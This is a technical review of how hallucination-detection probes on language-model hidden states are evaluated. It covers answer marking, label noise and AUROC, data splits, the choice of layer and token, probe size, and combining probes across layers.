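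For each of the remaining 37 relations, they wrote one sentence template, such as "{subject} served in {object}", and filled it twice for each subject, once with its own object and once with another subject's. They discarded facts in which the subject and object share a word, because the shared word in a sentence such as "Leeds Castle is located in Leeds" would suggest the answer. They also sampled subjects across levels of fame, with at most 30,000 per relation, so that well-known entities would not dominate the set. This produced 1,151,844 statements.

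The swaps produce relational errors because the new object comes from the same relation, as when one military branch replaces another. The false object is therefore always real and of the right type.

Some of these links may be true, because the 37 relations include citizenship, language spoken and place of work, and a person can have more than one of each. Many of the other swaps are much less plausible than a model's own errors. One test pair gives Korean as the original language of *Kahin Aar Kahin Paar*, which is in Hindi. A probe could reject that statement just because the title looks Indian. Saying that Barack Obama was born in Chicago is a much more plausible mistake. Spelling also reveals some answers about given names, and this kind of surface cue needs its own controls.

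The labels record whether a statement is true, not whether the model knows it. For a related dataset on sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim), Wu and Wei tried to keep only known facts. They asked a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, about both statements in each pair and kept the 71,708 pairs, about 12% of the Truth set, where it judged both correctly. Guessing at random on each statement would get both right 25% of the time, so passing this filter is weak evidence that even the small model knew the fact.

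### Marking free answers

A quick way to mark a free-form answer is to count the individual words it shares with a reference answer, as ROUGE-1 does. The usual ROUGE-1 score is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of the answer's words that match the reference, and recall R is the share of the reference's words that match the answer. Suresh and colleagues counted an answer as right if its ROUGE-1 score was at least 0.3.

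Suppose the reference is "Canberra". The answer "Australia's capital city is Canberra" has five words, one of which matches, so precision is 1/5, recall is 1 and the score is 0.33, which passes. "The capital city of Australia is Canberra" has seven words and scores 0.25, which fails. "Henry VII of England" scores 0.75 against the reference "Henry VIII of England" and passes, although it names the wrong king.

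Suresh and colleagues cite an earlier check in which such labels agreed with human ones 96% of the time. In *The Illusion of Progress*, annotators reviewed 200 answers from Mistral 7B and found that only 40% of those flagged as errors by ROUGE-L, a similar measure, were wrong, compared with 74% of those flagged by a judge based on GPT-4o mini. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because the 200 answers were chosen to include many on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed. Word overlap probably works well when answers are as short as the references and badly when they are full sentences.

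Bhatnagar and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o, as the judge. They gave it the question, the reference and the answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. A judge can recognise a paraphrase. It can also reject an answer that includes the right name in its reasoning but concludes with the wrong one, which string matching may count as correct.

A judge's verdicts depend heavily on its instructions. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, compared automatic labels with human labels for 900 answers from three small models. They distinguish between asking whether the reference supports everything in an answer and asking whether the answer is factually correct. If the reference is "William Shakespeare", the answer "William Shakespeare, who was born in Stratford-upon-Avon" fails the first test but passes the second.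 The table shows their combined results for the three models.

| Marking method | Correct answers marked wrong | Wrong answers marked correct | Share of the 900 mismarked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, with a cut-off tuned for each model | 63 | 195 | 29% |
| Model trained to check whether one text implies another | 468 | 6 | 53% |
| GPT-5.4, asked about support in the reference | 381 | 4 | 43% |
| GPT-5.4, asked about factual correctness | 76 | 47 | 14% |
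| Claude Opus 4.7, asked about factual correctness | 54 | 58 | 12% |
| Llama 3 8B, asked about factual correctness | 26 | 260 | 32% |

Human labellers marked 45% of the answers wrong, so marking every answer correct would have done about as well as GPT-5.4 with the first instruction. The tuned ROUGE-L cut-offs were between 0.03 and 0.07. A cut-off of 0.3 would have marked more of these answers wrong.

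Human labels are not perfect either. Two annotators independently marked 300 of the answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With this mix of right and wrong answers, that means they agreed on roughly 90% of them. Some of the best judges' measured error of 12% to 14% may therefore come from mistakes in the human labels.

A database can supply both the questions and the facts needed to mark the answers. *ERBench* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses rules about which entries in a table determine others. For example, a film's year, director and one of its stars usually determine its title, so a model can be asked whether there is a 2001 film starring Emma Watson and directed by Chris Columbus. To get full marks, the model had to answer yes and name the Harry Potter film in its explanation.

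On basic yes-or-no questions about airports, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 68% to 20% when its explanation also had to give the right entity. Llama 2 nearly always said no, so it answered only 5% of the basic film questions correctly but 100% of the negated ones. Marking only the negated questions would have greatly overstated its knowledge of films.

Oh and colleagues inspected 500 responses from each of six models by hand. The automatic check of the explanations was right for 95.5% of responses on average, ranging from 92.8% to 97.4%. It can fail when a wrong explanation happens to contain the right name, or when a model writes a name differently, such as "Harry J. Potter" for "Harry Potter". The method also works only for facts that someone has put in a table.

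Long answers are harder to mark because they contain many claims. Obeso and colleagues used a web-searching judge, which agreed with a human annotator on 84% of 50 entities. With a sample that small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 92%. When they planted 904 errors in passages paraphrased from Wikipedia, the judge found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. They also counted an entity as invented when the judge found too little information to decide, so some of their labels may reflect how hard a fact is to look up.

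### How marking errors limit AUROC

Even a perfect probe cannot reach an AUROC of 1 if some answers are mislabeled. Suppose it scores all 100 wrong answers above all 100 right ones, and a marker mislabels 5% of each group. Of the 100 answers marked wrong, 5 are then right, and of the 100 marked right, 5 are wrong.

The two groups form 10,000 pairs. In 9,025 of them, both labels are correct and the probe's ordering matches the labels. In another 950, one label is wrong, so the two answers are really of the same kind and the probe's ordering matches the labels in about half the pairs, or 475. In the last 25, both labels are wrong and the ordering is reversed. The measured AUROC is (9,025 + 475)/10,000, or 0.95.

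Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a general formula for random errors, where p is the chance that a label is wrong:

measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

With p = 0.05, a true AUROC of 0.90 is measured as 0.86, and 0.80 as 0.77. With p = 0.14, about the error rate of the better judges above, the highest measurable AUROC is 0.86.

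The formula matches the example because right and wrong answers are equally common. When errors are rare, the highest possible score is lower. If only 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the marker mislabels 5% of both the right and the wrong answers, the group marked wrong contains 95 wrong answers and 45 right ones. Almost a third of that group is right, and a perfect probe scores about 0.84.

Random label errors pull every probe's score towards 0.5 without changing which probe is best, at least in a large test set. Errors that follow a pattern can distort the results more. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) separates the average effect of label errors from the worst case, which stays severe however good the detector is. In the example with 200 answers, the worst case is mislabelling the right answers with the lowest scores and the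 wrong answers with the highest, which gives the perfect probe a score of 0.90 instead of 0.95.

Systematic marking errors can also raise a detector's score. If a marker tends to wrongly fail long answers, any detector that responds to length gets credit for agreeing with it. *The Illusion of Progress* tested a detector based on how low a probability the model assigned to its own words. For Mistral 7B on one question set, the detector's AUROC was 0.85 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.58 with a model judge. But for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the same change of marker raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.79. A trained probe is especially vulnerable because it can learn the marker's systematic errors from the training labels and then get credit for reproducing them in the test.

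Marking answers with a language model carries a similar risk when the detector is also a language model. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that when 15% of test labels were wrong, such detectors looked better than they were if a language model had supplied the labels, and worse if the wrong labels fell on easy items.

The choice of marker can therefore produce selection optimism, just as the choice of layer can. Ielanskyi and colleagues ranked 14 ways of measuring uncertainty. Answer length ranked in the top three on 31% of the question sets when the labels came from several judges, and on 56% when they picked the most favourable marker for it each time. They recommend computing the AUROC separately with several judges and averaging the results. With one judge, the estimate had a standard deviation of up to 0.04, which could easily hide a gap of 0.02 between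 a single-layer probe and a joint probe. Using four judges roughly halved the variation.

### Tracing facts to the training data

Sampling shows what a model can produce, but not whether a fact was in its training data. *LUMOS* checks this for OLMo 2, whose training data is public. The researchers counted exact matches of entity names in the data and wrote multiple-choice questions from passages the model had seen. For unseen facts, they used events after 25 March 2025. Sorting answers by whether the fact was seen and whether the answer was right gives four cases. A wrong answer about a seen fact suggests that the model failed to learn or retrieve it, while a right answer about an unseen fact suggests a guess or an inference.

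The 7-billion-parameter model did not always answer correctly about facts it had seen. It was right on 87% of questions about frequent entities and 54% of questions about entities that appeared only once, where guessing would give 25%. For the rare entities, a linear probe separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, scoring 84 out of 100. The researchers infer that the model had encoded these facts but failed to retrieve them. This goes somewhat too far, because hidden states can indicate that an answer is doubtful without containing the correct one.

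One correct multiple-choice answer is weak evidence that a model knows the answer. The unseen questions exclude every question that any of three OLMo 2 models answered correctly even once in 11 open-ended attempts. On one set of these questions, the largest model still chose the right option 44% of the time.

*LUMOS* also tests the confidence label by asking models whether their own answers are correct. The 32-billion-parameter model judged 84% of its answers correctly on academic questions from the training data, but only 55% on one set of unseen questions. The researchers call this a collapse of self-assessment. But 83% of its answers to the academic questions were right, so it could have scored 83% by always saying "correct". AUROC would be a better measure, because always giving the same verdict would score 0.5 on both sets.

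Exact matching against training data misses paraphrases and other names for the same entity, so a fact that looks rare may be common in the data. A match shows only that the text was there, not that the model learned anything from it. Few models have public training data, so for most of them the only firm evidence about what they could have known is that a fact dates from after training ended.

### Splitting the data

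A probe can also score well by memorising its training items. Suppose researchers sample ten answers to each of 100 questions, and the model gets all ten right for half the questions and all ten wrong for the other half. If they divide the 1,000 answers at random into training and test sets, nearly every test answer will have others to the same question in the training set. A probe that had only memorised which questions the model gets wrong would have an AUROC of 1, but it would do no better than chance on new questions. All answers to the same question should therefore go in the same set.

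Paraphrases of a statement should also stay in the same split. If the training set contains "The capital of Australia is Sydney" with the label "false", then testing the probe on "Australia's capital is Sydney" mostly tests its memory. Both statements in a pair should also be in the same split, since the label of one reveals the label of the other.

Keeping entities apart between the training and test sets is harder. Suppose the model knows almost nothing about a minor footballer, and the training set includes wrong answers about his birthplace. The probe may learn to predict an error whenever his name appears, so a wrong answer about his club in the test set would count as a correct detection. Researchers can prevent this by putting every question about a subject on the same side of the split. Separating the objects as well is often impractical, because an entity such as the United States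 is linked to a large share of subjects.

A different test holds out whole relations, as Wu and Wei did with the Truth set. A probe might train on birthplaces and political parties and be tested on military branches, so it could not succeed by learning which birthplaces suit which names. But one person can appear under several relations, so this split alone doesn't keep training and test entities separate. A strict test would hold out both subjects and relations, and discard any fact that joined a training subject to a test relation. The development data used to choose a layer needs the same separation, or the choice will favour layers that are good for memorising.

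### Labelling refusals

"I don't know" is neither a true nor a false answer to a question about the world, but many studies label answers only as correct or incorrect. Suresh and colleagues counted refusals as wrong because they wanted to find correct answers where these existed. *The Illusion of Progress* also counted them as wrong. Oh and colleagues counted them separately. In their results for the basic football questions, Gemini Pro's responses were 1% correct, 17% wrong and 82% unsure. Counting the unsure responses as errors would raise its error rate from 17% to 99%.

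Counting refusals as false statements can also inflate a probe's score, because refusals are easy to recognise from their wording. Suppose 40 of 100 answers marked as errors are refusals. A probe that detected every refusal and guessed on everything else would have an AUROC of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.70, even though it could not distinguish false statements from correct ones.

Suresh and colleagues checked for refusals by searching for phrases such as "don't know" and "cannot". On the two trivia sets, at most 10% of responses contained one, and some of those were not refusals, such as an answer about the song "Can't Hold Me Down". Any inflation in their trivia results is therefore probably small, but it would be larger for newer models that abstain more often.

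To find self-knowledge errors, researchers need to label refusals separately and then check whether the model can answer the question. They can ask it again, require a best guess, and mark several samples. If the model is reliably right, the refusal was needless. This only estimates the model's ability, because the new instruction may itself change how well it answers. In their main results, Oh and colleagues instead skipped questions about entities that a model said it did not know. That is reasonable for measuring factual accuracy, but it relies on the model's self-knowledge and removes any entity that the model knows but says it doesn't.

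## Reading one layer

Once researchers have marked the answers and split them into training, development and test sets, they can build a single-layer probe. They choose which layer to read, which token to read it at, whether that token comes before or after the model's answer, and what kind of classifier to use. They also choose how strongly to regularise the classifier, that is, to penalise large weights so that it relies less on accidents of the training set. For a linear probe, training then minimises

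average loss + λ‖w‖²

Here the average loss is the logistic loss from before, ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is 0 and the probe has more weights than there are training answers, it can usually fit every training label, including the wrong ones. If λ is very large, the probe picks up only the strongest patterns.

The straightforward procedure is to run the language model over the texts once and save the hidden states at every layer. Researchers then train one probe for each combination of layer and λ, keep the probe with the highest AUROC on the development set, and score it once on the test set. With 28 layers and eight values of λ, they train 224 small probes.

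### How the best layer moves

Wu and Wei trained a linear probe at every layer of seven Qwen2.5 models, using 100,000 labelled statements from their Truth set.

| Model size | Best layer | Depth | AUROC lost by reading the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 16 of 24 | 67% | 0.084 |
| 1.5B | 18 of 28 | 64% | 0.085 |
| 3B | 27 of 36 | 75% | 0.056 |
| 7B | 19 of 28 | 68% | 0.049 |
| 14B | 31 of 48 | 65% | 0.022 |
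| 32B | 45 of 64 | 70% | 0.025 |
| 72B | 64 of 80 | 80% | 0.018 |

The best layer was always between 64% and 80% of the way through the model and never the last one. Probes on the first layer did little better than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.60. The loss from reading the last layer shrinks as models grow, but it still matters at 72B, where the probe error with a million labels was only about 0.06. An extra 0.018 is a large relative increase.

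Results are similar when probes are trained on the models' own answers instead of paired statements. Bhatnagar and colleagues used answers to WebQuestions, a set of questions about named entities. For the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B, probe performance peaked around layer 20, next to the layer 19 that Wu and Wei found for the base version. It peaked about 80% of the way through Gemma 3 4B, but around layer 14 of 32 in Llama 2 7B, which is before the middle. Bhatnagar and colleagues think the last layers discard information about confidence because the model doesn't need it to predict the next token, but the small losses in the larger Qwen models suggest that much of it survives.

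Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) found in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* that the best layer also depends on the questions. They tested three Qwen3 models on trivia (TriviaQA), school mathematics (GSM8K) and medical exams (MedQA). For probes that read the hidden state after the answer, the median best depth was 68% on trivia, 69% on mathematics and 89% on medicine. Grouped by model size, the medians were 68% at 0.6B, 69% at 8B and 89% at 32B. Each median comes from only three results.

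Mrykhin and Malykh suggest counting layers back from the end instead, since the best layer was usually 7 to 11 layers from the end whatever the model's size. But this rule doesn't hold across question sets, for which the median best layer ranged from 3 to 15 layers from the end. Picking a layer in advance, such as the middle one or the one at 95% of depth, can therefore make a single-layer probe look worse than it is.

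### Choosing the layer automatically

Someone building a probe with labelled data can try every layer. In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (ICML, 2026), Wang, Cao and colleagues looked for a criterion that would pick a good layer without this search. They trained a small neural network on each layer and, for each criterion they tested, checked how well the network on the chosen layer did. The table shows average AUROCs on five question-answering datasets and two summarisation datasets, for the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

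| Criterion | What it measures | Llama, questions | Mistral, questions | Llama, summaries | Mistral, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RankMe | How many directions the hidden states spread across | 0.686 | 0.739 | 0.592 | 0.701 |
| Curvature (lowest) | How sharply the hidden state turns from one token to the next | 0.697 | 0.847 | 0.571 | 0.741 |
| Validation loss (lowest) | The trained probe's loss on development data | 0.725 | 0.846 | 0.591 | 0.712 |
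| Relative gradient norm | How strongly that loss pushes on the probe's weights | 0.688 | 0.771 | 0.577 | 0.730 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | How consistent those pushes are | 0.603 | 0.744 | 0.550 | 0.710 |
| Intrinsic dimension (highest) | How many numbers it takes to describe the hidden states | 0.684 | 0.807 | 0.600 | 0.734 |
| First effective peak of intrinsic dimension | See below | 0.725 | 0.853 | 0.608 | 0.771 |

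The last row is their own proposal. To estimate intrinsic dimension, they divide the distance from each answer's hidden state to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest. For points spread evenly through d dimensions, this ratio exceeds 2 with probability 1/2^d, which is 1/2 in one dimension and about 1/1000 in ten. Ratios close to 1 therefore indicate a high dimension.

Intrinsic dimension tended to peak once in the middle layers and again, often higher, near the end. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first peak reflects meaning and the second reflects wording, as the model prepares its next token. Their rule takes the first peak, but skips a peak if the dimension rises steadily over the following layers and ends above it. Suppose the dimensions of successive layers are 8, 10, 9, 11, 13, 14, 12, 11 and 10, and the rule looks three layers ahead. It skips the peak of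 10 because the next three values, 9, 11 and 13, rise steadily and end above 10. It then accepts the peak of 14 at the sixth layer, even if a later layer reaches 20. In most of their tests, the rule looked seven layers ahead.

Wang and colleagues conclude that none of the existing criteria was reliable. This is harsh on validation loss, which almost matched the new rule on questions but fell behind on summaries, by 0.017 for Llama and 0.060 for Mistral. Wang and colleagues did not test choosing the layer by AUROC on the development data, as *LUMOS* does, although that method selects directly for the reported score.

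The new rule usually picks a layer close to the best one. In eight of the ten combinations of model and question set, no other criterion found a better layer. The largest gap was on TriviaQA with Llama, where validation loss picked a layer with an AUROC of 0.786 and the new rule picked one with 0.752, at least 0.034 below the best. In a separate test with linear probes, the chosen layer always scored within about 0.002 of the best of the three layers on either side.

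That second test is also a reason to distrust small differences between layers. On the PsiLoQA question set, the AUROC was 0.885 at the chosen layer, 0.792 at the next and 0.856 at the one after. Neighbouring hidden states differ by a single update, so the dip probably comes from how that probe was trained rather than from a sudden loss of information.

The rule needs no labels, but training the probe usually still requires them. The rule also saves little time. Measuring all 32 layers of Llama took about 10 seconds, compared with 30 seconds to train and check a probe at each. The rule seems most useful when development labels are too few or too noisy to rank the layers.

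### Which token to read

The choice of token can matter more than the choice of layer. Wang and colleagues limited answers to 30 tokens. Mistral usually stopped after one sentence, while Llama often continued to the limit. When asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, Llama answered no, then wrote that both were American and changed its answer to yes. In other cases it repeated itself or changed the subject. The hidden state at the last token reflected all of this extra text.

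When they instead read the last token of the first sentence, the average AUROC on questions rose from 0.725 to 0.875 for Llama and from 0.853 to 0.869 for Mistral. If they also graded the shortened answers again, some of Llama's gain may come from cleaner labels, since an answer that contains both "no" and "yes" is hard to grade. The method also depends on the answer coming first, which isn't the case for a model that reasons before it answers.

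A probe can also combine several tokens. For Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA, Bhatnagar and colleagues found that reading only the last token gave an AUROC 0.011 to 0.023 higher than taking the average or maximum of each number across the question's tokens. Wu and Wei instead trained a one-layer probe to learn how much weight to give each of the last 64 positions. The learned weights did worse than the last token alone with 100 labels, by 0.028 to 0.065 depending on the model, but better with 10,000 labels, by 0.025 to 0.046.

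This matters when comparing single-layer probes with multi-layer ones, because many multi-layer probes also read several tokens. A gain of 0.04 that seems to come from the extra layers could come from the extra tokens instead.

In Wu and Wei's single-layer probe, the "last token" is a line break that comes after the statement, in the markup that introduces the model's turn. A probe trained on that token may not work on the statement's final word.

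### Question alone or question and answer

Bhatnagar and colleagues designed their DRIFT probe to read only the question, so that a monitor can act before the model has written anything. The probe takes the hidden states of all the question's tokens at one layer, usually past the middle. It feeds them into a small transformer, the same kind of network as the language model, which can relate the tokens to one another before producing a single score. If the score indicates a likely error, the system passes the question to a stronger model. A second version of the probe also reads the answer.

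The DRIFT probe is much larger than a linear probe, though still small compared with a language model. Its transformer versions have 4 million to 30 million weights, while a linear probe on Qwen2.5 7B has 3,584. Each cell below gives two AUROCs, the first from the question alone and the second from the question and answer together.

| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | MMLU-Pro | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
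| Llama 2 7B | 0.82, 0.89 | 0.80, 0.84 | 0.71, 0.78 | 0.81, 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.87, 0.94 | 0.83, 0.88 | 0.82, 0.87 | 0.84, 0.88 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84, 0.89 | 0.83, 0.86 | 0.75, 0.76 | 0.80, 0.83 |

NQ-Open contains questions typed into Google, and MMLU-Pro contains multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Adding the answer helped in all 12 cases, by 0.044 on average. The probe can also run partway through an answer. On MMLU-Pro with Qwen, its AUROC rose steadily as more of the answer was included, and was 0.049 higher with the whole answer than with the first 5%.

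With the answer included, DRIFT beat two other methods in 10 of the 12 cases. One was semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary. The other was HaloScope, which also reads hidden states but learns mainly from unlabelled answers. Neither comparison is quite even. HaloScope gets less information about which answers are wrong. Bhatnagar and colleagues also report the best-performing layer for each combination of method, model and question set, without naming separate data for choosing it. This can inflate the scores of DRIFT and HaloScope, but not those of semantic entropy, which has no layer to choose.

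They also did not compare DRIFT with a linear probe, so the scores show how much a classifier can get out of one layer, but not whether it needs millions of weights.

### Do larger classifiers help?

A linear probe's score rises or falls steadily as a number in the hidden state grows. Suppose one number is near 0 for wrong answers but near either −1 or 1 for right ones. A linear probe cannot separate them using that number alone, but a small neural network can, by learning to respond to values near 0. This advantage matters only if such patterns are common enough.

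Wu and Wei found almost no benefit from replacing the linear probe with a neural network that read the same layer of the language model. They gave the network one hidden layer of 16, 64 or 256 units and trained it on a million labels. Averaged over 13 models, the AUROC changed by −0.003, −0.004 and −0.001. The changes for individual models varied by about 0.01. They also tried classifiers that reduce the hidden state to a few dimensions and then make a prediction, with both steps linear. These performed much like the linear probe, but that result adds little evidence because two linear steps in a row are equivalent to one.

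Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, report the opposite for probes that score every token of an answer. They compared a linear probe with a multi-layer neural network on data from Obeso and colleagues, which consist of long texts with invented names, dates and citations marked. The table gives each probe's reported AUROC and the share of hallucinated tokens it finds when it wrongly flags 10% of the other tokens.

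| Test set | AUROC, linear | AUROC, neural | Share found, linear | Share found, neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.902 | 0.953 | 0.689 | 0.702 |
| LongFact, augmented | 0.889 | 0.940 | 0.610 | 0.640 |
| HealthBench | 0.965 | 0.955 | 0.735 | 0.770 |
| TriviaQA | 0.834 | 0.922 | 0.173 | 0.689 |

The AUROC figures are doubtful. For each probe on each of the four test sets, Liang and Wang report the same number, to four digits, for AUROC and accuracy, which are different quantities. On HealthBench, the figures are consistent with being accuracies. Combined with each probe's reported precision and recall, they imply that 2.9% of tokens were hallucinated, and this share is the same for both probes. A detector that never flagged anything would then be 97.1% accurate, better than either probe. On LongFact, the same calculation gives 18% for one probe and 9% for the other, so those figures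 make no sense as accuracies on the same text.

The share of hallucinated tokens found is probably a better guide. The neural network found a larger share than the linear probe on every dataset, but the difference was only 0.013 to 0.035 on the first three. The gain was large on TriviaQA because the linear probe did barely better there than flagging tokens at random.

Even if the gain is real, it may not come from the larger classifier. Liang and Wang also changed the training objective, adding terms that emphasise difficult tokens, treat neighbouring tokens as a group and discourage the probe from flagging too much. Removing the term for difficult tokens lowered the reported AUROC by 0.372, far more than the gap between the two classifiers. It is unclear whether the linear probe was trained with the same objective.

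The language model may have changed too. Liang and Wang describe it as frozen, but they also mention LoRA adapters (small sets of trainable weights added to a model) and a term that keeps the adapted model close to the original. They report that the neural probe led to better next-word prediction than the linear one, but a frozen model's predictions could not depend on which probe was reading it.

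The choice of layer may also matter. By default, Liang and Wang place their probe at 95% of the model's depth, whereas Wu and Wei tried several depths and found that the last layers were worse. Late layers may hold the information in a form that a linear probe reads poorly, and a neural network might recover some of it. In that case, a linear probe on a better layer could do as well with less computation. Liang and Wang searched for the best layer, but they report layer 29 for Qwen2.5 7B, which has only 28 layers.

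A probe may also need patterns to identify which tokens in a long passage belong to an invented name that it doesn't need to judge a single short statement. But long text doesn't always require an elaborate probe. In *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, Han, Band and colleagues (2025) tested models with up to 405 billion parameters and found that a lightweight probe did about as well as methods that sample many answers.

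For judging whole statements or answers, Wu and Wei's test is the better evidence, because it changed only the classifier and covered 13 models. Its million labels should also have been enough to reveal any advantage of the larger networks. For scoring individual tokens, the question remains open until someone compares the two classifiers with the same layer, labels and training objective.

### What a fair single-layer baseline requires

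For a fair comparison, researchers should tune the single-layer probe's layer and regularisation on development data and keep the test set for the final score. The single-layer probe should also have the same training labels, access to the same tokens and a similar amount of tuning as the multi-layer probe. Otherwise, the multi-layer probe may score higher because the single-layer probe was badly set up.

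Mrykhin and Malykh's main comparison shows how easily this happens. Their prompt embedding probe still reads one layer, but it adds a few trainable vectors to the model's input, typically five at the beginning. The language model itself stays unchanged, while these vectors are trained together with the probe's weights to make errors easier to detect in the model's hidden states. Vectors at the beginning change the hidden states of every token after them, so a monitor would need to run the text through the model a second time to avoid altering the original answer.

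This probe beat an ordinary linear probe in eight of nine combinations of model and question set. On TriviaQA, the results were as follows.

| Qwen3 model | Linear probe | Prompt embedding probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.766 | 0.793 |
| 8B | 0.762 | 0.856 |
| 32B | 0.755 | 0.868 |

Mrykhin and Malykh correctly chose the linear probe's layer on validation data, but left its regularisation at the default of the scikit-learn software library. With 10,000 training answers, that default corresponds to a λ of 0.00005, which can be far too weak when the hidden states contain large values. The linear probe's scores fell slightly as the models grew, although larger models have usually been easier to probe. Overfitting is a plausible reason, because larger models have longer hidden states and so give the probe more weights. Some of the apparent benefit of the added vectors could therefore disappear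 with a better λ. By contrast, Wu and Wei tried five depths and eight penalties for their single-layer probe and chose the best pair for each training run, but they don't state which data they used to choose it.

Choosing the layer on the test set inflates the score most when the set is small. With 1,000 test answers, half of them wrong, and a true AUROC of 0.85, the measured value has a standard error of about 0.012. If 20 layers were equally good and their errors independent, the best of them would score about 0.023 too high by luck. Real layers make similar mistakes, so the overstatement is usually smaller, but it can still exceed the gap between a single-layer and a multi-layer probe. With the 36,000 statements in Wu and Wei's test set, the same calculation gives an overstatement of about 0.004.

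A small test set also leaves the difference between two probes uncertain, even when the layer was chosen fairly. Mrykhin and Malykh scored both probes on the same answers and repeatedly resampled those answers to measure how much the difference varied. For the 8B model on mathematics, with 1,319 test questions, the prompt embedding probe was ahead by 0.062, with a 95% interval from 0.011 to 0.117. A test of that size could not reliably detect an advantage of 0.02 from reading more layers.

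## Combining probes trained separately on several layers

The best layer to probe varies with the model and the questions, and a small test set isn't always enough to identify it. Combining probes from several layers avoids having to choose one, but how much this improves detection depends mainly on whether the probes make different mistakes.

### Four combination rules

Suppose probes at five layers estimate the chance that an answer is wrong as 0.95, 0.45, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.35. With a threshold of 0.5, whether the answer is flagged depends on which of the common rules is used to combine the estimates.

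| Rule | Calculation | Result | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | Mean of the five scores | 0.51 | Yes |
| Majority vote | Number of layers above 0.5 | 1 of 5 | No |
| Most confident layer | Score furthest from 0.5 | 0.95 | Yes |
| Stacking | Second classifier trained on the five scores | Depends on its weights | Depends |

A majority vote ignores how far each score is from the threshold. With five probes, the vote total can also take only six values, so many answers tie. Using the most confident layer relies on whichever probe gives the most extreme scores, which may be extreme because the probe has overfitted.

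An average can use either the probabilities or the log-odds, which are the values of w·h + b before the sigmoid. Averaging log-odds gives confident layers more influence, since a probability of 0.95 becomes 2.9 while 0.45 becomes only −0.2. In this example, averaging the log-odds and converting back to a probability gives 0.57, while averaging the probabilities gives 0.51.

Stacking usually means a second logistic regression:

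p = sigmoid(a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + … + a_Kz_K + c)

Here z₁ to z_K are the scores from K layers, and the second classifier learns the weights a₁ to a_K and the constant c. It can give a reliable layer more weight than an unreliable one. But it receives only the scores, so it can't recover anything the layer probes have discarded. In the earlier example, a joint probe reached an AUROC of 1 by subtracting one layer's number from another's. The second layer's own probe, however, gave every answer the same score. Adding that score to the stack wouldn't change how the answers are ranked, so the AUROC would stay at 0.75.

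### Why stacking needs held-out folds

The second classifier should not be trained on the probes' scores for their own training answers. With 1,000 training answers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, a probe with almost no regularisation can fit every training label even at an uninformative layer, giving an AUROC of 1 on those answers and 0.5 on new ones. At a better layer, a well-regularised probe might score 0.88 on the training answers and 0.85 on new ones. A second classifier trained on those training scores would rely almost entirely on the useless probe.

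Held-out folds prevent this. Researchers divide the 1,000 answers into five groups of 200, train the layer probes on four groups and use them to score the fifth. They repeat this until each group has been scored, so every answer has scores from probes trained without its label. The overfitted probe now scores no better than chance, so the second classifier learns not to rely on it. The researchers then usually retrain the layer probes on all 1,000 answers.

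In *MULTIHALUDET*, Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi (2026) build a detector around this procedure. They reduce the hidden state at each of 32 layers to a few statistics, such as its length, its spread and how many of its numbers are close to zero. A neural network takes these statistics as input in order of depth, along with features of the model's next-token probabilities. They train five copies of the network, each on four fifths of the data, and record 576 internal numbers for every answer in the remaining fifth. Six classifiers make predictions from those numbers, and a logistic regression combines their predictions. This is stacking, but each classifier draws on all the layers, whereas a layer ensemble has one probe per layer.

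The table gives AUROCs for the full detector and for two reduced versions.

| Version | HaluEval, Mistral 7B | HaluEval, Llama 2 7B | TriviaQA, Mistral 7B | TriviaQA, Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full detector | 0.984 | 0.986 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| Last layer only | 0.933 | 0.937 | 0.926 | 0.930 |
| No held-out folds | 0.887 | 0.893 | 0.874 | 0.882 |

Leaving out the held-out folds lowered performance more than using only the last layer did. The single-layer comparison is less informative because the last layer is rarely the best one. Wu and Wei lost 0.049 by probing the last layer of a 7B model instead of the best layer, which is about as large as the whole drop from using only the last layer here. A well-chosen single layer might have avoided most of that drop.

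The high scores on TriviaQA also need some caution, because a detector could succeed partly by recognising who wrote an answer. The right answers are the dataset's reference answers, while a small model, Gemma 2 2B, wrote the wrong ones. The stacking is also unusual because it mixes internal numbers from networks trained separately on different folds. Unlike probabilities, these numbers don't generally mean the same thing in each network. This should make the second stage harder, so it is surprising that the detector did so well.

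### How much averaging can help

Averaging the layers' scores preserves the typical gap between wrong and right answers but cancels some of the variation that obscures it. To see how much, consider only answers with the same label. Suppose every layer's score has variance s² among them, and any two layers' scores have correlation r.

The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair of different layers. K layers contribute K variances of s² and K(K − 1) covariances of rs². Dividing the sum by K to get the average divides the variance by K²:

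variance of the average = [Ks² + K(K − 1)rs²]/K² = s²(r + (1 − r)/K)

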